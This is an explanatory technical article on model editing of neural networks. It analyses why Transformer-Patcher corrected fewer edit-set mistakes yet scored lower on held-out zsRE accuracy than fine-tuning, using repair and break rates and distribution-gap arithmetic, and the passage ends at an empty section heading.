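# Why fixing errors on an edit set may not raise held-out accuracy in model editing

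## Model editing, edit sets and test sets

Model editing changes a trained machine-learning model's output on particular inputs, usually to correct mistakes, without retraining it. A model that makes fewer mistakes on one set of examples may still do worse on fresh examples of the same task. *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the editing method that had fewer errors to correct finished with lower test accuracy than a rival. The paper suggests this may be because the corrected errors and the test examples came from different distributions.

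A model editor is a procedure that takes a trained model f and a corrected example (an input x with its right answer y) and returns a new model f′ meant to output y on x. The edit set holds the examples that someone runs through the model to find mistakes, and the editor then corrects each mistake. The test set holds labelled examples (inputs with their right answers) that play no part in training or editing, and test accuracy is the share of these that the model gets right. Much of the literature, including the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), uses the term "knowledge editing" because most edits concern facts.

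### Why people edit instead of retraining

The obvious way to fix a model's errors is to add the failed examples to the training data and retrain, but for large models this costs too much to do often. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) put a single training run of the language model LLaMA at 21 days on 2,048 GPUs and more than $2.4 million. A lookup table that overrides the model on known failures costs almost nothing, but Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Editable Neural Networks* that it stops working when a user words the question differently. If the errors are left until the next scheduled retraining, everyone who asks in the meantime gets the same wrong answer.

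The simplest editor is fine-tuning, which trains the model for a few more steps on the failed example until it gets it right. This usually works on that example, but it also changes the model's predictions on others, because in most networks every prediction depends on all the weights. Sinitsin and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with a test error of 6.3%. One edit by plain gradient descent changed the test error by 3.8 percentage points on average. Choosing a better optimiser and better layers to edit reduced this to 1.77 points.

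Other editors try to make the change more selective:

- Hypernetwork editors train a separate network to predict the weight change. In MEND, by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, small networks take the fine-tuning gradient (the direction in which ordinary training would move the weights) and convert it into a more targeted update.
- Locate-then-edit methods find the layer that appears to store a fact and calculate a new weight matrix for it. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, set out the standard version, the change Δ to the weights W minimises ‖(W+Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + β‖(W+Δ)K₀ − V₀‖². Here K₁ and V₁ are the layer's inputs and desired outputs for the edits, K₀ and V₀ are those for facts to preserve, and β sets the penalty for disturbing the latter.
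- Added-neuron editors leave the original weights alone. Transformer-Patcher adds a neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake and trains it to switch on for that mistake and stay off for other inputs.
- External-memory editors store the edits outside the weights and retrieve one when a new input resembles it. GRACE, the editor of Hartvigsen and colleagues, keeps the internal activation of each failed input with a replacement value and a radius. An input that falls outside every radius passes through the original model unchanged.

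Many studies test these editors on changes that do not correct mistakes. Sinitsin and colleagues assigned random labels to images, and De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, flipped the labels of a fact-checking model. Such edits are a reasonable test of whether an editor can change an output, but they give no reason to expect better test accuracy, because most of the new outputs are wrong. A failure to improve is puzzling only when the edits correct mistakes, as they do in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

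### Reliability, generality and locality

De Cao and colleagues illustrate what a good edit should do with a language model that answered "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia. After the edit, it answered "Windhoek", which illustrates *reliability*, the requirement that f′(x) = y on the edited input x. It also answered "Windhoek" to "How is Namibia's capital city called?", which illustrates *generality*, the requirement that f′(x′) = y for every input x′ that means the same as x. Asked for the capital of Russia, it answered "Moscow" both before and after the edit, which illustrates *locality*, the requirement that an edit leave answers to unrelated inputs unchanged.

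Terms vary between papers. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call the same three properties efficacy, generalization and specificity. De Cao and colleagues use "reliability" for changing a fact without harming the rest, and "generality" for the ability to edit a model that was not prepared for editing.

A more important disagreement is over what "unaffected" means. Yao, Wang and colleagues define locality in *Editing Large Language Models* as unchanged predictions, so f′(x) = f(x) on every unrelated input, whether or not f was right. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses the same definition. Huang and colleagues instead write f′(x) = y, where y is the true answer. Read literally, this would require the edited model to be right on every unrelated input, even where the original model was wrong. Their looser wording, that the model should "retain its accuracy",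 is therefore the one to follow.

Suppose the unedited model wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the Namibia edit happens to change that answer to Canberra. The edit then violates locality in the first sense but not in the second.

Editing can change many of a model's predictions while barely lowering its accuracy. When De Cao and colleagues edited a question-answering model by fine-tuning all its layers, the edited model kept only 67.55% of its original predictions on other inputs, but its test accuracy fell by only 4.5% of its starting value. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy, and this probably explains much of the difference, since a comparable model that Huang and colleagues trained got only 23.1% of its test questions right. De Cao and colleagues still argue for preserving the predictions themselves, because the operators of a deployed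 model may have analysed and tested its existing behaviour at length.

### Sequential editing and its measures

Researchers at first usually made one edit, measured the result, and restored the original model before the next edit. Sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, is much harder because it corrects mistakes as they appear and the edits accumulate in the same model. Ma and colleagues describe two ways it fails: later edits interfere with earlier ones (catastrophic forgetting), and the combined changes move the model too far from its original state (model collapse). Yao and colleagues found that ROME, a locate-then-edit method, still performed well after 10 successive edits but had degraded by 100. Current tests are far longer, with 8,000 edits made one at a time in *HiEdit* (2026) and 10,000 in the work of Liu and colleagues.

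The measures below come from Huang and colleagues, with the notation slightly tidied. Let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₛ, yₛ) be the edit set, in the order the model receives the examples. Let f₀ be the original model and fᵢ the model after example i. If fᵢ₋₁ already gives yᵢ on xᵢ, then fᵢ = fᵢ₋₁. Otherwise, the editor takes fᵢ₋₁ and the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) and returns fᵢ. An "edited i" is a position where the editor had to act.

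| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Initial mistakes (N) | number of i with f₀(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ |
| Number of edits (E) | number of i with fᵢ₋₁(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ |
| Success rate (SR) | number of edited i with fᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ, divided by E |
| Generalization rate (GR) | for each edited i, the share of rewordings x′ of xᵢ with fᵢ(x′) = yᵢ; then the average over the E edits |
| Edit retain rate (ER) | number of edited i with fₛ(xᵢ) = yᵢ, divided by E |
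| Training retain rate (TrainR) | correct answers of fₛ on a sample of the training set, divided by correct answers of f₀ on the same sample |
| Test retain rate (TestR) | correct answers of fₛ on the test set, divided by correct answers of f₀ on the test set |

SR checks each edit immediately after the editor makes it, while ER checks all of them at the end, so an editor that forgets can score 1.00 on the first and poorly on the second. (The formula for ER in the paper divides by the number of edits twice. This must be a slip, since the reported values reach 1.00.)

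TestR is the edited model's accuracy divided by the unedited model's accuracy. If editing takes a model from 60% to 57%, TestR is 0.95. The "performance deterioration" of De Cao and colleagues is 1 − TestR. Hartvigsen and colleagues use the term "test retention rate" for the edited model's score itself, without dividing by the unedited model's score. They report 0.69 for GRACE on question answering, where the unedited model scored 0.72, so the ratio is about 0.96.

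E and N differ because the model changes as it works through the edit set. By the time the model reaches an example, earlier edits may have corrected a mistake the original model made on it or broken an answer the original model had right. If A is the number of initial mistakes corrected this way and B is the number of right answers broken, then E = N − A + B. E is therefore below N when editing prevents more errors later in the edit set than it causes. Neither count includes test examples, so whether a low E should go with a high TestR depends on how much the edit set and test set have in common.

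### What it means for two sets to differ in distribution

A distribution is the population that a set of examples comes from, including how often each kind of example occurs. The edit set and the test set have a distribution gap when they come from different populations. Small chance differences between two samples of the same population are not a distribution gap.

One kind of gap is a different mix of labels, known as label shift. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example from diagnosis, in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, define it formally as p(y) ≠ q(y) and p(x|y) = q(x|y), where p and q are the two distributions over inputs x and labels y.

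For example, suppose a fact-checking model accepts too many false claims. If half the claims in the edit set are false, most corrections will push the model towards answering "false". If nearly all the claims in the test set are true, these corrections will fix few errors there and could cause the model to reject many true claims it had correctly accepted.

The other kind is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes, p(x) ≠ q(x), but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same, p(y|x) = q(y|x). The textbook's example is a classifier of cats and dogs that learns from photographs and then has to label cartoons. Correcting its errors on photographs might do little to reduce its errors on cartoons.

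*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the two kinds of shift can overlap. For factual questions they usually will. The question largely determines the right answer, so p(y|x) is almost guaranteed to stay the same, and a set with a different mix of answers must also have a different mix of questions.

Hartvigsen and colleagues edited a classifier of US Supreme Court documents using cases from 1992 to 2009 and tested it on cases from 1982 to 1991. Before editing, the classifier scored 0.55 on the later cases and 0.99 on the earlier ones. They describe this as label shift, but they also say that the rules for assigning topics changed over the decades. That is a change in p(y|x), which the textbook calls concept shift.

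### Why a local editor should barely move test accuracy

Fixing errors on an edit set may not raise held-out accuracy, for a reason that doesn't depend on distributions. If an editor is perfectly reliable, general and local, where local means that it leaves other predictions unchanged, the final model's predictions differ from the original's only on the edited inputs and their rewordings. A test answer can therefore change only if the test question restates one that the editor corrected.

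Suppose the original model gets 6,000 of 10,000 test questions right, and 20 of the 4,000 it gets wrong are rewordings of corrected questions. Correcting those 20 raises accuracy from 60.0% to 60.2%, giving a TestR of 1.003. If there were no such rewordings, TestR would be exactly 1, however many mistakes the editor had fixed. This would hold even if the edit and test sets came from the same population, as long as that population was large and rarely repeated a question.

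For test accuracy to rise noticeably, a correction has to change the model's answers to questions that only resemble the edited one. For example, teaching the model that the capital of Namibia is Windhoek would also have to stop it from naming Botswana as the capital of Botswana. Most users would welcome that change, but under the strict definition it is a failure of locality. Huang and colleagues list TestR among their measures of locality and treat a value close to 1 as success, so by their standard a good editor should leave test accuracy roughly unchanged.

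A TestR below 1 is harder to excuse, because the edits must have changed answers to unrelated questions and broken more right answers than they fixed wrong ones.

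## An experiment with fewer errors to fix but lower test accuracy

Huang and colleagues presented Transformer-Patcher at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. They tested it on FEVER, a set of factual claims that a model labels true or false, and on zsRE, a set of factual questions. The experiment was small by later standards. Its two models had 110 million and 139 million parameters, and its longest run made 3,558 edits. Ma and colleagues have since made 20,000 edits on FEVER and 500,000 on another collection of facts, in models with six to eight billion parameters. The older experiment is still useful because it recorded both how many mistakes came up during editing and how accurate the models were on a test set afterwards.

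### How one neuron corrects one mistake

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are stacks of layers, and each layer contains a feed-forward network. Its input is a vector q that represents one position in the text, and it calculates

a = Act(q·K + bₖ) and FFN(q) = a·V + bᵥ

Here K and V are weight matrices, bₖ and bᵥ are constant offsets, and Act is a function that lets positive numbers through and turns strongly negative ones into zero or nearly zero. Each neuron is one column of K (its key) and the matching row of V (its value). The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value is what it then adds to the output.

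Huang and colleagues call each neuron that Transformer-Patcher adds a "patch". If it has key kₚ, offset bₚ and value vₚ, the output of the last feed-forward layer becomes

FFN(q) + aₚvₚ, where aₚ = Act(q·kₚ + bₚ)

When aₚ is zero, the model behaves exactly as before. Otherwise the patch adds a multiple of vₚ, and no later layer can cancel the change. The fact-checking model needs one patch per mistake. The question-answering model writes its answers in pieces called tokens, so the editor adds a patch for each wrong token, up to five per answer.

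The editor trains a patch by minimising three losses together:

- The edit loss is the task's usual training loss on the corrected example. It pushes the model towards the right answer.
- The activation loss, exp(−qₑ·kₚ − bₚ), shrinks as the patch responds more strongly to qₑ, the input behind the mistake.
- The memory loss keeps the patch silent on other inputs. The editor stores the q vectors of 40,000 other examples, at first all from the training data, and scores each one by exp(q·kₚ + bₚ). The loss is proportional to the average of the 1,000 highest scores, so training works hardest on the stored inputs most likely to set the patch off. A further term penalises stored inputs that score close to the mistake itself.

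The memory loss has ten times the weight of the other two in the total loss, and it is the main thing keeping edits local. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the test retain rate on zsRE fell from 0.996 to 0.154 in runs of about 139 mistakes. With the memory loss in place, the average size of a patch's activation was 6.78 on its own mistake and 0.10 on mistakes sampled from the test set, so a patch could correct few of the test mistakes.

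The method's results on later models vary. Yao and colleagues found it generally stable over a run of edits, but its success rate on zsRE was 97% with the language model GPT-J and only 31% with T5-XL. They suggest that T5's encoder, which the patch does not touch, may still hold the old fact. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, measured 89% on the newer Qwen3-8B and argue that fitting a neuron to a single example often leads to overfitting. On LLaVA, which answers questions about images, *Towards Meta-Cognitive Knowledge Editing for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports 82% for runs of 10 edits and 71% for runs of 100. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, consider neuron-adding editors unsuitable for very large editing jobs because the memory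 and computation they need grow quickly with the number of edits.

### The data and the rival editors

Huang and colleagues used BERT for the claims in FEVER and BART for the questions in zsRE. BART answered without looking anything up, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. For each dataset, they split the original training data into a new training set, a validation set and an edit set, and used the original validation set as the test set. FEVER had 10,496 claims in the edit set and 10,444 in the test set, while zsRE had 5,317 questions in the edit set and 24,051 in the test set.

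The experiment used two run lengths. Each short run started from the original model and used one of 20 parts of the edit set, which gave about 63 mistakes per run on FEVER and 139 on zsRE. The long run used the whole edit set as a single stream. The puzzling result comes from the long run, which compared Transformer-Patcher with two other editors.

One was fine-tuning of all the model's weights with a KL penalty, which discourages changes to the model's output probabilities on a batch of stored examples. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.)

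The other was SERA, an external-memory editor that keeps a list of corrected examples. A separately trained classifier predicts whether a new input matches any example on the list. If there is a match, SERA returns the stored answer. Otherwise, the original model answers. SERA is a simplified version of SERAC, which uses a second model to compose the answer when it finds a match. Huang and colleagues dropped the second model because BART had trouble reproducing the stored answers.

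### Results of the long runs

The table gives the long-run results in the notation of the earlier table of measures. The last column is the test retain rate multiplied by the original test accuracy, which was 23.1% on zsRE and 76.9% on FEVER.

| Dataset | Editor | E | GR | ER | TrainR | TestR | Test accuracy after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE (N = 2,766) | Transformer-Patcher | 2,308 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.912 | 0.948 | 21.9% (−1.2 points) |
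| zsRE | Fine-tuning + KL | 2,821 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.936 | 0.974 | 22.5% (−0.6 points) |
| zsRE | SERA | 3,558 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.728 | 0.694 | 16.0% (−7.1 points) |
| FEVER (N = 1,231) | Transformer-Patcher | 998 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 76.9% (no change) |
| FEVER | Fine-tuning + KL | 1,250 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 77.1% (+0.2 points) |
| FEVER | SERA | 1,588 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.717 | 0.709 | 54.5% (−22.4 points) |

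On zsRE, Transformer-Patcher had 458 fewer mistakes to correct than the original model would have made. Each question in the stream was new to the editor, so E also measures accuracy on questions not yet used for editing. The original model answered 48% of the edit set correctly. The patched model answered 57% correctly when it first saw each question, a gain of almost 9 points, but its test set accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Fine-tuning did slightly worse than the original model on the incoming questions, at 47%, but lost only 0.6 points on the test set.

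That difference of 0.6 points is about 144 of the 24,051 test questions. It looks larger in the retain rates (0.948 against 0.974) because the original model got so few test questions right. Retain rates also don't reflect changes from one wrong answer to another, which is why Wan and colleagues object to measuring locality by accuracy when the starting accuracy is below 30%.

On FEVER the two editors rank in the same order, but the gap is only about 16 claims out of 10,444, so it is best treated as a tie. More notably, Transformer-Patcher's accuracy on incoming claims rose from 88.3% to 90.5%, but none of this gain appeared on the test set.

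SERA had the most mistakes to correct and the lowest test accuracy on both datasets. Its 54.5% on FEVER is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing between two options. False matches are the likely cause. As the list of stored examples grows, the classifier has more chances to match an input to the wrong one. In the short runs, where the lists were much shorter, SERA's test retain rate was still 0.916 on FEVER and 0.901 on zsRE. Each false match on the edit set also adds a mistake to correct, which would explain why E rose so far above N.

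SERA ranks behind the other two editors on both the number of edits and test accuracy. The two rankings differ only in the order of Transformer-Patcher and fine-tuning.

### A distribution gap as the explanation

Huang and colleagues call the result seemingly inconsistent, because one would expect a model with fewer future errors to do better on the test set. They mainly suggest that the edit set and the test set differ in distribution, and as evidence they cite the original model's accuracy on each. The table below also gives its accuracy on the 10,000 training examples sampled for TrainR.

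| Dataset | Training sample | Edit set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 94.1% | 88.3% | 76.9% |
| zsRE | 56.6% | 47.9% | 23.1% |

The 25-point gap between the edit set and the test set on zsRE must come from how the two sets were put together. The model had trained on neither, so memorised answers cannot explain the gap, and with thousands of examples in each set, chance would produce a difference of only about a point.

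But lower accuracy on the test set shows only that its questions are harder for the model, not that corrections fail to transfer to them, and a set with more errors has more to repair. The gap was also the same for every editor. It could explain why Transformer-Patcher's gain on the edit set did not reach the test set. Explaining why its test accuracy fell, or why it fell further than fine-tuning's, would require a further assumption, such as that patches fire wrongly more often on unfamiliar kinds of question.

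The training retain rate allows a partial check. The training sample comes from the same original data as the edit set. If the gap were the whole explanation, Transformer-Patcher should beat fine-tuning there. On zsRE it did not: its training retain rate was 0.912, against 0.936 for fine-tuning. In accuracy, that is a loss of 5.0 points against 3.6. The patches had even learned to stay silent on 40,000 examples from the same training data, which should have protected the training sample better than the test set. (On FEVER, Transformer-Patcher was ahead by 0.001, too little to count either way.)

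This is a serious objection to the distribution gap as a full explanation, but the model had trained on the examples in the sample and had probably memorised some of the answers it got right. Editing could disturb those answers and still help on new questions from the same source. The low E suggests that Transformer-Patcher did help on new questions, although some of these may have been reworded versions of questions it had already corrected, depending on how the splits were made.

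The validation set would have allowed a better check. It also came from the original training data, but the model's weights had not been fitted to it, and for zsRE it held 15,982 questions. Accuracy on this set before and after editing would have nearly settled whether the ranking of the two editors reverses when the source of the questions stays the same, but Huang and colleagues do not report it.

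### Overfitting as the explanation

They also suggest that the patched model may slightly overfit the edited examples, fitting them at the expense of others. This would explain the losses on both the training sample and the test set without assuming that the two sources differ.

The size of the patched model makes some interference plausible. Huang and colleagues report that BART grew by 4.5% over the long run. Each patch has about 1,500 parameters, so this growth corresponds to roughly 4,000 patches, more than the layer's original 3,072 neurons. With that many patches, even very selective ones could do harm. If each patch were wrongly activated by one question in 40,000, independently of the others, about one question in ten would activate at least one patch.

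Transformer-Patcher's test retain rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of edits. In the short runs it fell by 0.004 over about 139 mistakes, or 0.003 per 100. In the long run it fell by 0.052 over 2,308 edits, or slightly more than 0.002 per 100. Many small errors that add up would produce this pattern, although two run lengths are limited evidence. On FEVER, however, about 1,000 patches did no measurable harm.

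Huang and colleagues add that a closer fit to the edited examples may be desirable in practice, because a model should fit the data it receives after deployment. This is reasonable if the edit set resembles what users will ask and the test set does not. An operator would then accept a loss of 1.2 points on the test set for a gain of almost 9 points on incoming questions. The 5-point loss on the training sample is harder to dismiss, since that sample comes from the same source as the edit set. Huang and colleagues recommend collecting the mistakes for long-term use, periodically fine-tuning the original model on all of them, and then removing the patches.

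### Forgotten edits and single runs

The fine-tuned model also lost most of its corrections. Its edit retain rate on zsRE was 0.14, so at the end it still got only about 400 of its 2,821 corrected examples right, while the patched model still got about 2,240 of its 2,308 right. This matters a good deal for ranking the two editors, because the model with the higher test accuracy is the one that lost most of its corrections. E and TestR also describe rather different models in the case of fine-tuning, because E counts mistakes made during editing and TestR measures only the final model.

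Each long-run figure comes from one pass through the edit set, and Huang and colleagues report standard deviations only for the short runs. In those runs, the test retain rate of fine-tuning on zsRE had a standard deviation of 0.020, not much less than the long-run difference of 0.026 between the two editors. On FEVER the standard deviation was 0.011, larger than the long-run difference of 0.002. The long runs may vary more or less than the short ones. The test sets are large enough that the choice of test questions is unlikely to have produced the difference on zsRE, but the order of edits might have.

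The two editors ranked in the opposite order in the short runs on zsRE. Averaged over 20 runs, Transformer-Patcher had a test retain rate of 0.996 and fine-tuning had 0.925, which correspond to test accuracies of 23.0% and 21.4%. This difference is far larger than the one in the long run.

Two changes reversed the order. Transformer-Patcher fell from 0.996 to 0.948, as one might expect with many more patches. Fine-tuning rose from 0.925 to 0.974, although it made some 20 times as many edits, and its training retain rate also rose, from 0.889 to 0.936. This is odd, because Huang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning does more damage as editing continues, and they do not discuss the rise. Training on thousands of correct answers may have gradually repaired the harm done by the early edits, or the run may have ended at a good moment by chance. If fine-tuning had stayed at 0.925, Transformer-Patcher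 would have had fewer mistakes to correct and higher test accuracy, and there would have been no contradiction to explain.

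## The arithmetic of repaired and broken answers

Editing can change test accuracy only by correcting answers that the model had wrong or by breaking answers that it had right. Any explanation of the zsRE result must involve at least one of these effects.

### Repairs, breaks and the net change

Let e be the original model's error rate on the test set. The repair rate r is the share of those errors that the edited model gets right, and the break rate b is the share of the originally right answers that it gets wrong. Out of n test examples, en start out wrong and (1−e)n start out right. Editing repairs r·e·n and breaks b·(1−e)·n, so

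change in accuracy = e·r − (1−e)·b

The formula only counts repaired and broken answers, so it holds for any editor and any test set. Suppose the model gets 10% of test examples wrong (e), and the editor repairs 5% of those errors (r) and breaks 1% of the right answers (b). Out of 10,000 examples, it repairs 50 of the 1,000 errors and breaks 90 of the 9,000 right answers, so accuracy falls by 0.4 points, from 90.0% to 89.6%. This can happen even if the editor fixed every mistake it was shown, with a success rate and an edit retain rate of 1.00, because neither rate appears in the formula.

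The two rates come from software engineers who repair image classifiers, and *Arachne* (2019) defines both. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, warn that the break rate usually matters more, since a decent model has far more right answers than wrong ones. Their method adjusts a small number of weights to fix errors on a "repair set", and they then measure both rates on a separate test set. They compare it with retraining on data that includes the failed examples. Their figures give a check on the formula:

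| Dataset and network | Method | Original accuracy | r | b | Change by the formula (points) | Reported change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 8-layer network | NeuRecover | 96.2% | 13.4% | 1.7% | −1.11 | −1.07 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 network | NeuRecover | 89.7% | 18.1% | 1.7% | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8-layer network | Retraining | 74.6% | 38.1% | 11.1% | +1.44 | +1.45 |

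The small differences arise because the published rates are averages over several data splits. The two traffic-sign networks had almost the same break rate, but the 8-layer network lost accuracy while the other gained. It had so few errors left to repair that it would have lost accuracy even with the other network's repair rate.

In the last row, retraining repaired the answers on about 970 of 10,000 test images and broke about 825, a net gain of about 145. Accuracy can therefore stay nearly flat while many answers change. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that when developers replace one language model with a newer version, the updates with the smallest gains break the most answers. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of a fact-checking model, about 13% of its other predictions changed, while accuracy fell by 2.25% of its starting value. With two labels, every changed prediction is either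 a repair or a break. If that model's accuracy started near 77%, like that of the comparable model Huang and colleagues trained, about 5.7% of all claims went from wrong to right and 7.4% from right to wrong.

Published rates of broken answers, which research on model updates calls "negative flips", do not always have the same denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of flips by the total number of examples, which gives (1−e)·b. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the number of examples the old model answered correctly, which gives b. On the zsRE test set, the first figure would be less than a quarter of the second.

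The repair rate also needs careful reading, because it may cover only some of a model's errors. In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) repair one kind of error at a time in an image classifier, and their repair rate covers only test errors of that kind. In one case their method fixed about 12 of 13 targeted errors and broke 5.7% of the right answers, a trade-off they consider reasonable. The model had about 8,630 right answers, so the method broke roughly 490 of them while making 12 targeted repairs. Accuracy fell by several points unless the method also fixed hundreds of other errors by accident.

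### The break-even point and the test retain rate

Accuracy stays the same when repairs and breaks cancel out, which happens when

b = r·e/(1−e)

Dividing the new accuracy by the old accuracy, 1−e, gives the test retain rate:

TestR = 1 + r·e/(1−e) − b

The factor e/(1−e) is the number of wrong answers for each right one. The original accuracies on the two test sets used by Huang and colleagues, 76.9% and 23.1%, happen to sum to 100%, so the two sets' factors are reciprocals.

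| | FEVER | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Factor e/(1−e) | 0.30 | 3.33 |
| Break-even b when r = 5% | 1.5% | 16.6% |
| TestR when r = 5% and b = 5% | 0.965 | 1.116 |
| Highest possible TestR (r = 100%, b = 0) | 1.30 | 4.33 |

An editor with the same repair and breakage rates on both test sets could thus lower accuracy on FEVER and raise it on zsRE. A TestR of 0.95 means a loss of 3.8 accuracy points on FEVER but only 1.2 on zsRE. A TestR of 1 on zsRE is also weaker than it looks, because an editor that repaired 5% of the errors there and broke no correct answers would score 1.17.

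Wrong answers are harder to repair by chance on zsRE than on FEVER. On FEVER, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, but on zsRE a random change almost always gives another wrong answer. An editor that changed 5% of all answers at random would have r = b = 5% on FEVER, but on zsRE it would have b = 5% and r close to zero, for a TestR of about 0.95. Transformer-Patcher scored roughly this in the long run, so slight random damage would be enough to produce its result.

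The difference of 0.026 between Transformer-Patcher and fine-tuning on zsRE could arise because fine-tuning repaired 0.8 percentage points more of the errors, because it broke 2.6 points fewer of the right answers, or from some mixture of the two. Huang and colleagues report only the ratio, so their results don't show which occurred. Knowing this would help distinguish between their two explanations, since a distribution gap would mainly lower r, while overfitting to the edited examples would mainly raise b.

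### How a distribution gap lowers the repair rate

An edit repairs a test error if it also corrects the model's answer to that test question. The repair rate r is the share of the test set's errors that at least one edit repairs and no other edit undoes. If the edits mostly concern one subject and the test errors mostly concern another, r will be small however well the editor generalises within a subject.

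For example, let the edit set hold 1,000 questions, 900 on geography and 100 on music, and let the test set be 10% geography and 90% music. The original model gets 40% of the questions wrong in both subjects, so N = 400 and test accuracy is 60%. Compare two editors:

- The local editor fixes each mistake and changes nothing else. No question repeats, so it has to make all 400 edits, and test accuracy stays at 60%.
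- The broad editor also repairs 25% of the other geography errors, but breaks 5% of the right answers in both subjects. (To keep the sums simple, assume that this happens after the first few edits.) The geography error rate falls from 40% to 33%, because editing removes 10 points of error and adds 3. The music error rate rises to 43%.

The broad editor therefore makes 900 × 0.33 + 100 × 0.43 = 340 edits. On the test set its error rate is 0.1 × 33% + 0.9 × 43% = 42%.

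| Editor | E | Test accuracy, 10% geography | Test accuracy, 90% geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 400 | 60% | 60% |
| Broad | 340 | 58% | 66% |

The broad editor has fewer mistakes to correct but lower test accuracy, as Transformer-Patcher did. If the test set had matched the edit set, the broad editor would have been ahead on both measures. The identity gives the same result, because only 10% of the test errors are on geography, which makes r 2.5% instead of 22.5%, while b is 5% either way. The ranking flips once geography makes up less than 30% of the test set.

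The loss in test accuracy in this example comes entirely from the broken answers, not from the gap. If the broad editor broke nothing, its test accuracy would be 61%, still higher than the local editor's. By the formula for TestR, Transformer-Patcher must have broken at least 5.2% of its right answers on the zsRE test set, and more if it repaired any wrong answers.

The example also has a large distribution gap, even though original accuracy is 60% on both sets. A distribution gap can therefore matter without the difference in accuracy that Huang and colleagues cite.

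A gap might also affect b. Answers that the model only just gets right are probably easier to break, and a harder test set may contain more of them. De Cao and colleagues found that most of the labels their fact-checking editor flipped by mistake belonged to claims the model had been unsure about. But Sheng and Lu, who studied updates between versions of open-weight language models, found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers broke, and explained less on harder tasks.

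### Errors are a selected sample

Even when the edit set and the test set come from the same source, the corrected examples do not follow the distribution of that source. The editor acts only where the model is wrong. If p(x) is the distribution of inputs and e(x) is the probability that the model is wrong on x, the mistakes follow the distribution

p(x | wrong) = p(x)·e(x)/e

Suppose the edit set and the held-out set are each 90% geography and 10% music, and the model gets 5% of the geography questions and 55% of the music questions wrong. Its overall error rate is 10%. Music then accounts for 55% of the corrections, while geography accounts for 95% of the right answers that editing could break.

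This selection does not necessarily lower the repair rate, because the test errors have the same mix of subjects as the errors in the edit set. But it could put right answers at risk, since the corrections include no examples of what the model should keep doing. With r = 5% and b = 1%, accuracy would again fall by 0.4 points, even though there is no gap between the two sets.

In sequential editing, this selection also shifts during the run, as earlier edits repair some errors and introduce others.

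Many editors also use examples that the model already gets right, to avoid breaking them. Transformer-Patcher and fine-tuning with a KL penalty store examples for this purpose. Tokui and colleagues choose the correctly answered examples with the largest remaining error, reasoning that these are closest to being wrong and that protecting them will protect the rest.

Ishimoto and colleagues compared their method with one that fine-tunes a single block of the network until it gets a few dozen failed examples right. The fine-tuning method's break rate was on average 20% higher, which they describe as overfitting. But its repair rate on unseen errors of the targeted kind was also 10% higher, so it generalised to similar errors and did not simply memorise the examples.

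### Why E and test accuracy measure different things

The number of edits E accumulates over the run as the model changes. The model that answers the tenth question has had at most nine edits, while the model that answers the last may have had thousands. N − E, the errors pre-empted minus the errors introduced, therefore covers every version of the model in the run, whereas test accuracy measures only the final one.

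This difference in timing could produce the puzzling pattern without a distribution gap. For example, an edit set of 1,000 questions and a test set from the same source might both have an original error rate of 40%. Early in the run the editor repairs 10% of the errors, and this share stays constant. The share of right answers it breaks rises steadily from zero to 10% by the end. Over the edit set it pre-empts 40 errors and introduces about 30, so E is about 390, below N = 400. But on the test set, the final model gains 4 percentage points from repairs and loses 6 from damage, so its accuracy falls from 60% to 58%.

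Timing is probably not the main reason for the zsRE result. Transformer-Patcher's TestR was already slightly below 1 after the short runs, so there is no sign that later damage wiped out an early gain.

The running count also gives a minimum for the repair rate on the edit set. Let r′ be the share of the N initial mistakes that earlier edits had already repaired when the model reached them, and b′ the share of the initially right answers that earlier edits had broken by then. For an edit set of s examples,

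E/N = 1 − r′ + b′·(s−N)/N

For Transformer-Patcher on zsRE, E/N is 0.834, so r′ was at least 16.6%. If it had repaired the same share of the test errors, its TestR of 0.948 would require a break rate of about 60%. Nothing else in the results suggests that much damage, since the final model still got 97% of its corrected examples right. It must therefore have repaired a much smaller share of the errors on the test set than on the edit set.

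This is better evidence for a distribution gap than the difference in original accuracy, but it does not show what the gap consists of. The two sets may cover different subjects, or the edit set may contain more rewordings of its own questions. The same calculation is inconclusive on FEVER, where r′ was at least 18.9% and a break rate of 5.7% on the test set would cancel repairs at that rate.

### What domain adaptation theory guarantees

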